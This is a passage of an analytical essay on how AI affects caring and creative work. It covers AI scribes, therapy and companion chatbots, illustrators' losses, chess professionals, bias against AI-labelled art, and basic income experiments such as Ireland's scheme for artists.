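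Paperwork is the part of caring work that Graeber would most have liked to get rid of, and AI has reduced it somewhat. An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note for the doctor to check. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got a scribe. Those with scribes spent 16 minutes less on notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, a drop of about 10 percent. Their total time on the records system fell by 13 minutes, and they saw about half a patient more each week. Their time on records outside working hours didn't change significantly.

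A doctor with 24 hours of appointments a week would save about 40 minutes with the scribe. She would also fit in half an extra visit on average, which would take 15 of those minutes if a visit lasts half an hour. The other 25 may go to her patients or to a lunch break. Clinicians mostly chose for themselves whether to have a scribe, so keen users may have gained more than other clinicians would. But only about a third of those with a scribe were known to use it in at least half of their visits, and heavier use might have saved more time.

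Relief from note-taking seems to matter to doctors beyond the time it saves. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of the research, describes a trial in which Lukac and colleagues randomly gave 238 outpatient doctors one of two AI scribes or neither. Doctors with either product reported a lighter workload, but only one of the products cut the time spent on notes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe, and clinicians said they could pay closer attention to patients. That study had no comparison group, and 30 days may be too short for the novelty to wear off. Still, a doctor who doesn't have to remember everything for the note can listen better, even if she finishes work at the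 same hour. Rebecca Mishuris, a senior author on the study of five health systems, thinks the time saved is unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*.

AI scribes also make mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, another review, mentions a randomised trial in which the drafts contained clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. Doctors therefore end up editing a machine's work, as many translators do, but few people went into medicine because they loved writing notes.

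Hospitals may use the time that AI scribes save to see more patients. At UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, doctors with scribes saw 2.8 percent more patients but billed for 5.8 percent more work, so each visit brought in more money. The scribe may have recorded work that doctors used to forget to bill for. A commentary quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* warned that health systems would squander the benefit if they converted the saved time into more visits. Graeber worried about this kind of change, which makes the consultation easier to count without making it better.

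Nurses have seen less of the benefit so far. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that 25 percent of American nurses surveyed in 2026 had used AI at work in the previous month, and that 60 percent of those exposed to it said their employer hadn't trained them adequately. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, objects in *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* that AI lets hospitals watch nurses closely and could leave nurses legally liable for a machine's errors. One critic quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’* said hospitals feed the data into software that makes bad staffing decisions to save on wages. The Michigan hospital association denies that AI is a monitoring tool.

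The people making these claims have an interest in the outcome, whichever side they are on. But nurses at 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, a large American chain, sought and won protections against AI, so the worry isn't limited to union leaders. Doctors have mostly got software that takes notes for them, and mostly by choice. A nurse who gets software that records what she does would be right to see it as a new version of Graeber's Queensland forms, though she no longer has to fill them in herself.

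### Therapists and companions

The evidence that machines can do caring work itself is strongest for mild mental health problems. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to twelve weeks with a chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Students who used the chatbot ended about 2 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than students in either other group. Their well-being also improved more than that of students in group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups. Among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9 percent of the chatbot group no longer had clinical levels at the end, against 14.4 percent after group therapy and 9.8 percent on the waiting list, according to ConsultantLive.

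Those figures make the chatbot look somewhat better than it was. Group therapy hardly reduced anxiety more than waiting did, so the chatbot beat a treatment that wasn't working for anxiety, and nobody in the trial had one-on-one therapy. A human support team was also on call around the clock and received an alert when the system detected acute distress, according to EurekAlert!, and the researchers said AI was no substitute for human treatment.

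Other results vary. A 2025 trial found that a chatbot called Therabot worked better than a waiting list for depression, anxiety and disordered eating, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, which pools earlier trials, found a moderate effect on depression and none on anxiety, the reverse of what the results from the Israeli students would suggest. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites one review in which the benefits had largely vanished after three months, and another in which only 16 percent of interventions using chatbots like these had been rigorously tested.

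Many of these trials compare the chatbot with a waiting list because that is what many people would otherwise get. If a student talks to a chatbot while waiting months for a therapist, no therapist loses work. Comparing the chatbot with a therapist becomes important when a clinic considers using it instead of one.

Chatbots have been less successful as companions. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-term students to text a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a better mood after chatting with it than after journaling. But only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness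 fell by about 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. These students were also the most likely to keep up the habit afterwards. However, a fellow student can become a friend to spend time with in person, which would ease loneliness for reasons that have little to do with the texts.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also found no overall effect of a companion chatbot on loneliness in a 21-day trial with 183 people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links longer use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being, though people who already have little company may be the ones who turn to chatbots.

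Ruo-Ning Li, who led the Canadian study, thinks students may have missed the chance to give something back, since they were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam. Graeber had a similar idea about paid care. He wrote that everybody tries to understand how other people feel, and that this becomes work when all the empathy is on one side. People who pay for care are partly paying for the right not to wonder how the carer feels. A chatbot fully meets that standard because its user never has to wonder, but that also seems to make it poor company.

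### Jobs and pay

All these trials measured exam marks, symptoms or minutes, so they don't show what is happening to carers' jobs. General employment figures show no sign of a collapse like the one in film or publishing. Health care accounted for most of the jobs that the American economy added in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of home care aides to grow by about 17 percent between 2024 and 2034, and the number of primary school teachers to fall slightly because there will be fewer children. An ageing population explains most of the growth, and the forecast predates the strongest AI models, so it is weak evidence either way about how AI will affect these jobs.

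The growth fits Graeber's forecast that work would become more like caring, but the pay is still low. The median home care aide earned only about $35,000 in 2024. AI could even push carers' pay down without automating any care. In the earlier example, a nursery could fill its posts at £24,000 because enough people would give up £6,000 to leave an insurance office paying £30,000. If AI takes over much of the office's work and its pay falls to £27,000, the same people will work at the nursery for £21,000. The children will need as much care as before, and the staff will like the job as much, but their alternatives will be worse. A shortage of nursery staff would limit the fall in pay, as would a public budget that fixed their pay.

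In clinics, the clearest candidates for replacement are the human scribes some hospitals pay to follow doctors around and write their notes. Many are students hoping to get into medical school. At two American emergency departments, human scribes cut doctors' documentation time by 36 percent, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. The AI saved much less time in ordinary clinics, although those are a different setting. AI is far cheaper, so hospitals may prefer it even if it saves less time. Writing notes is tedious, but it also let these students watch doctors work.

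### The patient machine and the hurried nurse

Suppose a woman in hospital is frightened the night before an operation and wants to ask, for the fifth time, what the anaesthetic will do. Her nurse is kind but has seven other patients and can give her only two minutes. The chatbot on her phone will answer as often as she likes without hurrying her. She prefers the chatbot, and it is hard to say she is wrong.

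Graeber would probably have answered that the woman was choosing between a machine and a hurried nurse, and that hospitals had made the nurse hurry. Nurses in Massachusetts again reported too little time with patients in their union's 2026 survey, according to Mass Insider (2026). Her choice would show what she thinks of nurses only if she were also offered one with half an hour to spare. Many patients would then put the phone away. Some would still use it because they were ashamed of the question or hated to be a nuisance, and for them the help is good partly because no person is involved.

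What she wants also matters. If she wants to know how the anaesthetic works, she needs a clear and correct answer, and it makes no difference who gives it, just as the GRE students learned about as much from either kind of tutor. If she wants to feel calmer, a machine may help with that too, since Sam improved students' moods. But if she wants another person to know that she is frightened, a machine can't satisfy that wish, whatever words it produces. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist who studies conversation, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the "sense of being known by another person".

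One way to tell these wishes apart is to imagine that she had been deceived. Suppose she had received kind texts all evening that seemed to come from the nurse, and learned in the morning that software had written them. The facts about the anaesthetic would still be useful, and she would still have slept better. But she would feel that she had lost the part of the care that depended on a person giving it.

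Being able to ask how the carer is probably matters more the longer the care lasts. A patient about to have surgery may be glad not to have to ask. Someone who lives in a care home for six years and never has the chance to ask anybody is in much the same position as the students who talked to Sam. The Canadian study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks AI companions might still help isolated old people, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do. That is plausible for people who would otherwise have no company.

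Whether the alternative to the machine is an empty room depends partly on what managers conclude from patients like the woman with the phone. If they take her preference as a reason to employ fewer nurses, the remaining nurses will have less than two minutes for her, and even more patients will say they prefer the machine in the next survey.

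## Whether automation would take away meaning and recognition

If hospitals employ fewer nurses and publishers fewer illustrators, the change destroys something that wages don't show only if four claims are true:

1. The jobs give people meaning and recognition.
2. AI removes the jobs, or the parts of them that people like.
3. The people affected won't find the same things elsewhere.
4. The gains to everybody else don't make up for the loss.

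The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Someone could accept the first three and still welcome automation, because patient tutors and cheap pictures are worth having.

### What the jobs give people

An illustrator usually gets more out of a good book cover than the fee. The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020) call one of these other rewards achievement. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, they argue that automation opens "achievement gaps" in jobs where people could once achieve something. They judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort or time it took, and whether the person chose to do it. A lottery winner has achieved nothing, because buying the ticket led to the fortune only by luck. They don't treat effort as essential, so a Mozart opera is no less an achievement if he wrote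 it more easily than a lesser composer would have.

They also think that meaningful work has to actually be good, not just seem good to the worker. A trader who finances illegal arms deals may enjoy the job as much as one who finances health care in poor countries, but they wouldn't call the arms trader's work meaningful.

Achievement fits creative work better than caring work. A care assistant who coaxes a man with dementia into eating his lunch has done something valuable and difficult, but he will need lunch again tomorrow. The job is more likely to give her his company and the knowledge that he needed her. Danaher and Nyholm accept that work can also offer community, skill, independence and the respect of colleagues, so a worker could lose more than achievement.

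The claim that creative and caring jobs give people meaning is the safest of the four. Most people, when they have to choose, prefer a well-paid job with little meaning to a badly paid one with a lot, but that is weaker evidence about the people who hold these jobs. In the example of the thousand potential illustrators, the average person values the work at 10,000 a year on top of the pay, but the average among those publishers hire is 17,500. Real teachers and carers were also among the Europeans least likely to feel useless.

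### Whether AI takes the good parts

AI can leave people employed but remove what they liked about the job. Danaher and Nyholm describe three ways of working with a machine. People may direct it, as engineers do when they design a car that robots build. They may maintain it, which makes them something like a touring musician's road crew, who matter to the concert but don't play. Or they may follow its instructions, as a warehouse worker does when she walks a route an algorithm planned.

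Even people who direct a machine may have little to be proud of. AlphaGo's programmers built a system that plays the board game Go, but they didn't work out its winning moves, some of which surprised them.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that Danaher and Nyholm's argument lacks a premise. Even if some achievements disappear, they would still have to show that automation removes more chances for achievement than it creates. Scripter thinks automation can spread achievement or replace one kind with another. He also finds it odd that they use warehouse workers and delivery drivers as examples of people with achievements to lose. He thinks these workers lose independence, which is a real loss but not a loss of achievement.

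Scripter is right that only evidence can settle this, and so far the evidence differs by occupation. Translators who now correct a machine's drafts mostly have a worse task than before. Doctors have handed over some note-taking, which few will miss. The university teachers who designed their own AI tutors gained an interesting task. They and the doctors mostly chose the tools, while agencies imposed the change on many translators.

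Shortages also protect some carers' jobs. If a hospital needs 100 nurses and can find only 80, software that does the work of the missing 20 takes nobody's job, though it does weaken the case for a pay rise.

### The hope that AI will remove pointless jobs

AI might instead remove the jobs that Graeber considered pointless. Goldberg's New York Times article *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?* describes Brad Wang, a software engineer who spent 15 months at Google on a project that his superiors knew would never launch. He compared it to baking a pie that would go straight into the bin. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, told Goldberg that people who lose such jobs to machines tend to end up in more meaningful ones. He said they at first insist that no robot could do their work, but later decide that no human should have had to do it.

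The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is trying to speed this up. He started a movement in which professionals who consider their jobs meaningless meet to encourage one another to do something more useful. A fellowship also pays 24 people to move into work such as fighting the tobacco industry. That is a small number compared with Goldman Sachs's estimate, which Goldberg also cites, that AI could eventually automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

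There may be fewer pointless jobs to remove than this hope requires. Goldberg, citing Dur and van Lent, reports that a quarter of workers in rich countries think their jobs may be pointless. But most of those workers were undecided about whether their jobs were useful.

Software may not remove pointless jobs, because somebody wants them to exist. Graeber used the word *flunky* for a pointless worker whose real task is to make a boss look important. A chatbot can answer the phone, but it does less for a boss's standing than a person at a desk outside the office. Wang expects that if AI writes the pointless code, engineers will find other ways to chase promotions. Employers buy software to save money, and they can do that by replacing an illustrator as easily as by replacing a box-ticker.

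Dull jobs also help pay for work people care about, and many novelists support their writing this way. Kelly Eden, a magazine writer, used to draft emails for the owner of a chocolate company at 50 cents a word, until the owner switched to ChatGPT. The economist Simon Johnson told Goldberg that he would worry about eliminating pointless jobs even if Graeber was right about them, because they support the middle class. Many people have started office careers as secretaries, paralegals and assistants.

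The jobs that replace them could be even duller. The economist David Autor expects companies to hire many people to check AI's output, and thinks they will be "bored silly". The sociologist Allison Pugh has studied shop workers whose employers installed self-checkout machines. The workers lost their conversations with ordinary customers and now deal mostly with people annoyed by the machines. Kelly may be right about what happens over several generations, but that is little help to a secretary who is 50 now.

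### What the illustrators would lose

Suppose publishers use AI to cut their 250 illustration posts to 100. The 100 keenest people value the work at 18,000 a year or more, so publishers can cut the wage from 25,000 to 22,000. The wage falls by 12 percent, while total worker surplus falls by 84 percent, from 625,000 to 100,000. This seems to support the view that most of the loss does not show up in wages.

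But much of the lost 525,000 is ordinary pay. The 100 who keep their jobs lose 3,000 each, and publishers gain that 300,000. The 150 who leave lose the other 225,000, an average of 1,500 each. The one least keen on drawing loses nothing, because that person was no better off drawing than in an office, where anyone in the example can earn 40,000.

A net loss of 1,500 a year seems very small for people who have lost work they love. They valued that work at an average of 16,500 a year each, or 2.475 million in total, and they now earn 15,000 more each in the office. Graeber would have refused to subtract one from the other. An economist would answer that the illustrators had made this exchange themselves when they accepted lower pay to draw. Someone who will draw for 15,000 less than she could earn elsewhere, but not for 16,000 less, values drawing at between 15,000 and 16,000 a year.

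The more people want the work, the smaller the measured loss:

| People who want the work | Wage with 250 posts | Wage with 100 posts | Surplus with 250 posts | Surplus with 100 posts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 22,000 | 625,000 | 100,000 | 525,000 |
| 5,000 | 21,000 | 20,400 | 125,000 | 20,000 | 105,000 |

With five times as many applicants, the loss is a fifth as large, because the illustrators had already given up nearly all the benefit of the work by accepting lower wages. It may be right to infer from artists' low pay that they love their work, but it doesn't follow that they would lose a great deal from automation.

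By the same measure, carers may have more to lose than artists. If AI replaced all 250 illustrators, they would lose an average of 2,500 a year each. But if the occupation had 900 posts, publishers would have to pay salaries of 38,000 to fill them, and illustrators would lose an average of 9,000 a year each. Nursing and teaching are more like the larger occupation, so nurses and teachers could lose a lot even if the gap in pay is small.

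### When the small loss is misleading

These sums assume that an illustrator can earn 40,000 in an office job. After twenty years of drawing, she may be able to earn only 30,000 there. If that is true of all 150 who leave, together they lose another 1.5 million a year, more than six times the 225,000. Recent graduates may lose close to what the simple sum suggests, and people in mid-career far more. Scripter also mentions Brett Karlan's argument that losses of this kind fall especially on people who were already disadvantaged.

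The sums also leave out what illustrators lose if their skill stops being rare. Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying he could no longer be at the top even if he became the best player. According to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*, he had regarded Go as an art and an extension of his own character, and he said that losing "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing".

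Tournaments continued, and Lee could have kept entering them. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he told The New York Times that people used to be in awe of originality, but that much of this awe had vanished since AI appeared. In his case, AI took away recognition without taking away work, so no calculation based on jobs would include the loss.

Suppose 1,000 people can draw well enough to be illustrators, and each takes pride in it worth 2,000 a year to them, whether or not they draw for a living. If that pride disappears once anybody can produce such pictures, they lose 2 million a year in total. Wages and worker surplus would not reflect this loss, because the pride never affected who took which job. Cheap pictures might also lower illustrators' standing with other people by lowering their pay, since Enke found that people judge how much a worker contributes partly by what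 the worker earns.

Not every champion feels as Lee did, and he has since found other work. Jo (2026), in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, describes him as a special professor at a South Korean university who tells business leaders that only humans have conviction, philosophy and narrative. But few displaced workers are famous enough for a university to offer them a new role.

Finally, AI may also automate the office. If pay there fell from 40,000 to 30,000, publishers could fill their 100 posts for 12,000 instead of 22,000. The illustrators' surplus would still be 100,000, because it measures only how much better off they are than they would be in the office. Yet all 1,000 people would be 10,000 a year worse off. If the office closed, there would be no next best job to compare with.

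### Chess after the machines

People usually answer Lee Sedol with the example of chess. The game was not diminished when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though commentators had thought it would be, according to Fortune (2016). *State of Chess* (2026) reports that people played about 23 million games against one another on Chess.com on a single day in February 2026. That is a better sign of the game's popularity than the 250 million members announced in *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026), which include everyone who ever registered.

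Stafford concludes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that performance alone doesn't give an activity its meaning. People like playing chess, and they admire champions for their effort. This seems right, but it concerns players and spectators and doesn't address what became of the professionals.

In *When machines take over*, the Düsseldorf sociologist Anicker (2025) draws on 271 hours of commentary on major chess tournaments between 2013 and 2024. The best program's rating is about 760 points above the highest any human has reached, roughly the gap between a world champion and a decent amateur. Professionals have lost their authority over what counts as good play. Commentators call a move a mistake when the computer's assessment drops, and if they admire a move the computer rates poorly, they call it good "practically speaking". Players memorise long computer-generated openings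 without fully understanding them, so they often go wrong soon after an opponent deviates.

In other ways the professionals gained. Computers let commentators show a large audience who was winning, which made the games exciting to people who couldn't have judged themselves. Prize funds grew, and some players found they could earn more by streaming than by winning. One of the best players in the world said he wouldn't have entered a qualifying tournament for the 2024 world championship if he couldn't have made videos about his games afterwards.

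Anicker warns that chess was a fortunate case. Computers never found a guaranteed winning method that players could memorise, and audiences enjoy watching people suffer and make mistakes. Most work doesn't have these advantages. Few people want to watch an illustrator draw a cereal box, and patients don't want a nurse to make mistakes with their medication.

Chess also depends on keeping computers out. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* describes a dispute at the 2006 world championship over whether arbiters should attend toilet breaks, in case a player was consulting a phone, and the later scandal in which Magnus Carlsen suspected an opponent, Hans Niemann, of cheating. Organisers can search a tournament hall, but no one can search the homes of everybody who sells a drawing, so some artists have begun to film themselves at work.

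### Drawing at weekends

People still play chess for pleasure even though machines play it better. A former illustrator can likewise draw at weekends, and Danaher and Nyholm suggest that achievement outside paid work may be the ultimate answer to achievement gaps. People would also choose such projects freely, which they often can't do with jobs.

Hobbies replace less than they seem to, though. Every illustrator in the example could already have taken the office job and drawn at weekends, yet each still valued illustrating for a living at 15,000 or more. That amount is what the job is worth to them beyond the hobby. Hobbies would reduce their loss only if automation also gave them more free time or a better audience.

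Amateurs can face achievement gaps too, as Danaher and Nyholm admit. Scripter describes a related idea from the philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, the "striving gap", in which people can no longer sensibly try to bring about a valuable result because machines already do. The doctoral student who got stuck on a problem and then watched ChatGPT solve it seems to have felt something like this. A striving gap matters less to someone who draws because drawing is absorbing than to someone who wanted to make a picture that the world lacked.

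Caring survives better as an unpaid activity because its value often depends on who does it. A chatbot doesn't replace a man's visits to his sister in hospital, and only the students who texted a stranger rather than a machine became less lonely. But people need time and money to care for others unpaid, and a former nurse who visits her neighbours can't use most of her training.

Danaher and Nyholm also consider how workplaces could make up for the loss. An employer could give workers more independence, but they suspect this would mean little if the remaining task were stapling paper. Workers could take pride in what the whole team produces, though only if their own part seemed necessary. Or they could add something distinctive at the end. The American furniture company Sticks finishes every piece with hand-drawn artwork, and customers pay for it. This last option depends on customers caring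 whether a human did the work.

### Whether audiences care who made it

Researchers have tested this by showing people identical works with different labels. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled such experiments and found that an AI label slightly reduced how much people liked a picture and moderately reduced how meaningful they found it. The effect varied with participants' age, which suggests that attitudes are changing between generations. The experiments appeared between January 2017 and September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*, so most predate today's image generators.

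Experiments with fiction and poetry found a similar result. Justin Berg and two colleagues ran 16 experiments with 27,000 people and found that saying AI was involved lowered ratings of identical writing by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty, including describing the work as a collaboration. The experiments ended in June 2024, and the researchers don't claim to know whether the penalty will last. Haverals (2025) found in *The human-authorship halo* that AI models also favoured text labelled as human-written, by about 26 percentage points, a larger bias than people showed.

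The penalty isn't universal. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 Americans a very short story by the AI model Claude and told some of them that a human had written it. Average ratings were similar, at 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, although the experiment had too few participants to detect a small effect. Readers who saw the human label typically guessed that the story took about two and a half hours to write, compared with six minutes for those who saw the AI label. Those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more.

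Recognition is also different from payment. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that ChatGPT had written it, and the rest assumed that Brown had. Those who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, and the gap was largest for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit.

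Before rating the story, both groups said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of dull typing they would do, to read the rest of it. The two groups' offers differed by 0.2 cents and about two seconds. About 37 percent of participants said they would have paid more for human writing, but even their offers were about the same in both groups.

How people spend a few cents on the end of a story is a poor guide to what they spend on a novel by an author they love. Participants also decided in private, while someone who buys a handmade bowl may want guests to know it's handmade. Still, the results are bad news for anyone who hopes that admiration for human work will keep illustrators in business, because a 6 percent advantage in ratings doesn't help much against a nearly free alternative.

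Without a trustworthy label, human artists may lose the credit as well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or AI. The typical reader got 60 percent right, and the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both made by AI. Readers were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite, whether or not it was. Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47 percent of favourites were made by AI. In every group, from the most hostile to the keenest, at least a third of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed was human-made.

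Respect for human artists therefore seems to be real, but people often give it to the wrong pictures. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known human works and half made by AI, and concludes that artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly marking the difference between human and AI work. The research paper, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, also found that people valued work made by a human and AI together less than purely human work but more than work made by AI alone. An illustrator who uses AI to keep up with her competitors may therefore lose some of the respect people give to purely human work.

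### What everyone else gains

In the illustrator example, the gains look much larger than the loss. If AI's pictures cost almost nothing, publishers save 3.75 million a year on the 150 posts they cut and another 300,000 on the 100 they keep. That is nearly eight times the illustrators' loss of 525,000. The change would do more harm than good only if readers valued AI's pictures less than the illustrators' by more than about 23,500 a year for each lost post, and the experiments on labels make that seem unlikely.

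But the answer changes once we include the other losses. If the 150 who leave earn 10,000 less than the example first assumed, and all 1,000 people who can draw lose pride worth 2,000 each, the total loss is 4.025 million, almost exactly what publishers save. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, the example shows that the case for automation depends heavily on how easily people can move to other work and how much their pride is worth, not only on how cheap the pictures are.

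Automation also mostly benefits different people from those it harms. Publishers keep the savings or pass them on through lower book prices, so a former illustrator gains only what she saves when buying books.

New creators gain too. A father who can't draw can now use AI to illustrate a story for his daughter. By Danaher and Nyholm's standards he achieves less than an illustrator would, because he puts in little effort and does little to cause the picture. He may not care, because he only wanted the picture.

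The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful about professional artists. In *Someday we will all be artists*, he argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things they value because a person made them. When he discovered the band Geese, he began reading about its members almost at once, and the more he learned about them, the more the songs meant to him. He compares AI to photography, which appeared in 1839 and put many portrait painters out of business. Painters then turned to what a camera couldn't do, and produced Impressionism and much of modern art.

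This argument is convincing about painting as an art but less so about the painters themselves. Monet was born in 1840, so the painters who made the most of photography's arrival were mostly not the ones who had lost clients to it. A reader who commented on Imas's essay also objected that photography automated only the copying of appearances, while AI can also draft, imitate styles and supply technique. The reader concluded that more people will make art but fewer will gain lasting recognition for it.

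Imas's own theory partly supports that objection. According to Velikov, Imas argues in *What Will Be Scarce?* that people want many things partly because others want them and can't have them. This could make human work more valuable, but only for a limited number of artists, because recognition that depends on exclusivity can't go to everybody. Imas imagines most people eventually doing something like an artist's work. They might well enjoy it, but they couldn't all be admired for it as Lee Sedol was.

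Automating caring work most clearly helps people who would otherwise go without the care, such as students who could never have paid for a human tutor. It is much less clear that the gains outweigh the losses when a hospital replaces nurses it already employs, because patients may lose human company and the nurses may have more to lose than illustrators do.

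## Basic income and protection for human work as remedies

Graeber proposed only one remedy, a basic income, and did so reluctantly. He worried that reviewers would judge the whole book by it, and he distrusted policy, which to him meant a few officials imposing their decisions on everybody else. He preferred to back the solutions of movements already working on a problem, but nobody was campaigning against pointless jobs, and he couldn't picture what such a campaign would demand. He thought that shorter working weeks probably wouldn't make employers abandon the jobs, and that a new agency to judge which work was useful would soon fill up with pointless jobs of its own.

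Graeber thought the same would happen with a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it, but he gave the idea only one short sentence. This is too quick, because care homes and schools that can't find staff have plenty of real work to offer, and a job brings colleagues and a position, which a monthly payment doesn't. Creatives Rebuild New York, a programme funded by charitable foundations, tried something similar on a small scale by paying artists salaries of $65,000 a year for two years. The Rockefeller Institute's *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts* describes a survey in which 91 percent of respondents said the salary gave them a sense of financial security. But it is much easier to find useful work for a few hundred artists than for everyone who is unemployed.

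### Why Graeber wanted a basic income

Graeber liked basic income because it would get rid of officials. His friend Leslie worked for a British charity, helping people claim benefits they were entitled to. The forms required certain words that only trained advisers knew, and she also had to fill in forms for the trusts that funded her. She told him that at least 20 percent of people who qualify for a means-tested benefit give up on claiming it. Graeber therefore wanted everyone, including billionaires, to receive enough to live on, since checking who was rich would bring the officials back. He wanted to keep free public services such as Britain's National Health Service, and opposed versions of basic income that would replace them.

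A basic income would also make it easier to leave a bad job. Sadomasochists can use an agreed safe word to stop the game, Graeber wrote, but "You can't say 'orange' to your boss". If Annie could walk out of the medical-cost company without losing her income, her boss would have to treat her better. She could also go back to teaching preschool. In the WPR interview *Anthropologist David Graeber Delves Into Phenomenon Of What He Calls Pointless Work*, he also argued that everybody should get paid for contributing to a culture, which everybody does just as they contribute to a language.

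He took seriously the objection that people would busy themselves only with things that interested nobody else, and that the streets would fill with bad poets. He guessed that no more than 10 or 20 percent of people would do this. Since 37 to 40 percent of workers already thought their jobs were pointless, he argued, freedom could hardly make things worse. But this reply depends on the YouGov figure. In the international survey that Dur and van Lent used, only 8 percent of workers thought their jobs useless, and if that is nearer the truth, 20 percent of people writing bad poetry would make things worse. A fairer reply is that these people would at least enjoy what they were doing.

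The effect of a basic income on wages depends on why they are low. If they are low because willing workers compete for the jobs, the payment could push illustrators' wages down further, because people whose rent is covered tend to care less about extra money. In the example of the thousand potential illustrators, the 250th keenest valued the pleasure of drawing at 15,000 a year, so publishers paid 25,000. If a basic income led everyone to value that pleasure 20 percent more, the 250th would value it at 18,000 and the wage would fall to 22,000. Employers offering dull work would have to pay more. The inverse relation might therefore get stronger in the wage statistics while doing much less harm.

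If people instead think that good work should be its own reward, a basic income wouldn't change their minds, and some might say that it gave nurses enough money. But it could weaken moral envy. The mechanic's child could afford the unpaid years that lead to a career in human rights law, and people may be less likely to resent noble work if they could have done it themselves.

### The Irish experiment

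No country has tried Graeber's version, but Ireland has tried a smaller one for artists. The government chose 2,000 artists and arts workers at random from about 8,200 eligible applicants and paid them €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year, from August 2022 to February 2026. The payment was taxable, and recipients could earn any amount on top of it. Applicants had to send two pieces of evidence that they worked or had trained in the arts, and two rejected grant applications could count as one piece, according to Feldkircher and O’Donnell (2024), in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*. Another 997 applicants formed a control group and got €650 a year for taking part. Both groups answered the same long survey every six months, and the evaluators compared how much each group had changed since the first survey.

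In the second-year evaluation, *Basic Income for the Arts*, Feldkircher and O'Donnell (2025) found that recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group. About half of the extra time went on making work and most of the rest on activities such as research and experiments, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025). Recipients also finished 3.9 more pieces every six months. According to RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts*, about 31 percent of recipients could live on their arts work alone, compared with 22 percent of the control group, and recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7 out of 10, compared with 6 for the control group.

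Almost 30 percent of recipients still couldn't afford two or more basic items, such as a warm coat. That was down from 56 percent at the start but about twice the national rate. And 54 percent had recently felt downhearted or depressed, compared with 75 percent of the control group.

In *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026) of King's College London praise the trial's rigour, noting that paying people well to answer the surveys kept nearly everyone in the study. But the surveys rely on what artists said about themselves. Recipients knew that good results might persuade the government to continue the scheme, and the control group had just lost a lottery for about €50,000. Both could have widened the gap in reported wellbeing between the two groups.

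The trial supports Graeber's belief that people who don't have to work will do something anyway, but it gives less support to the idea that they will look after one another. After a year, recipients had an extra hour of leisure a week but did no more care work or volunteering outside the arts than the control group. This is unsurprising, since the government picked the recipients for being artists.

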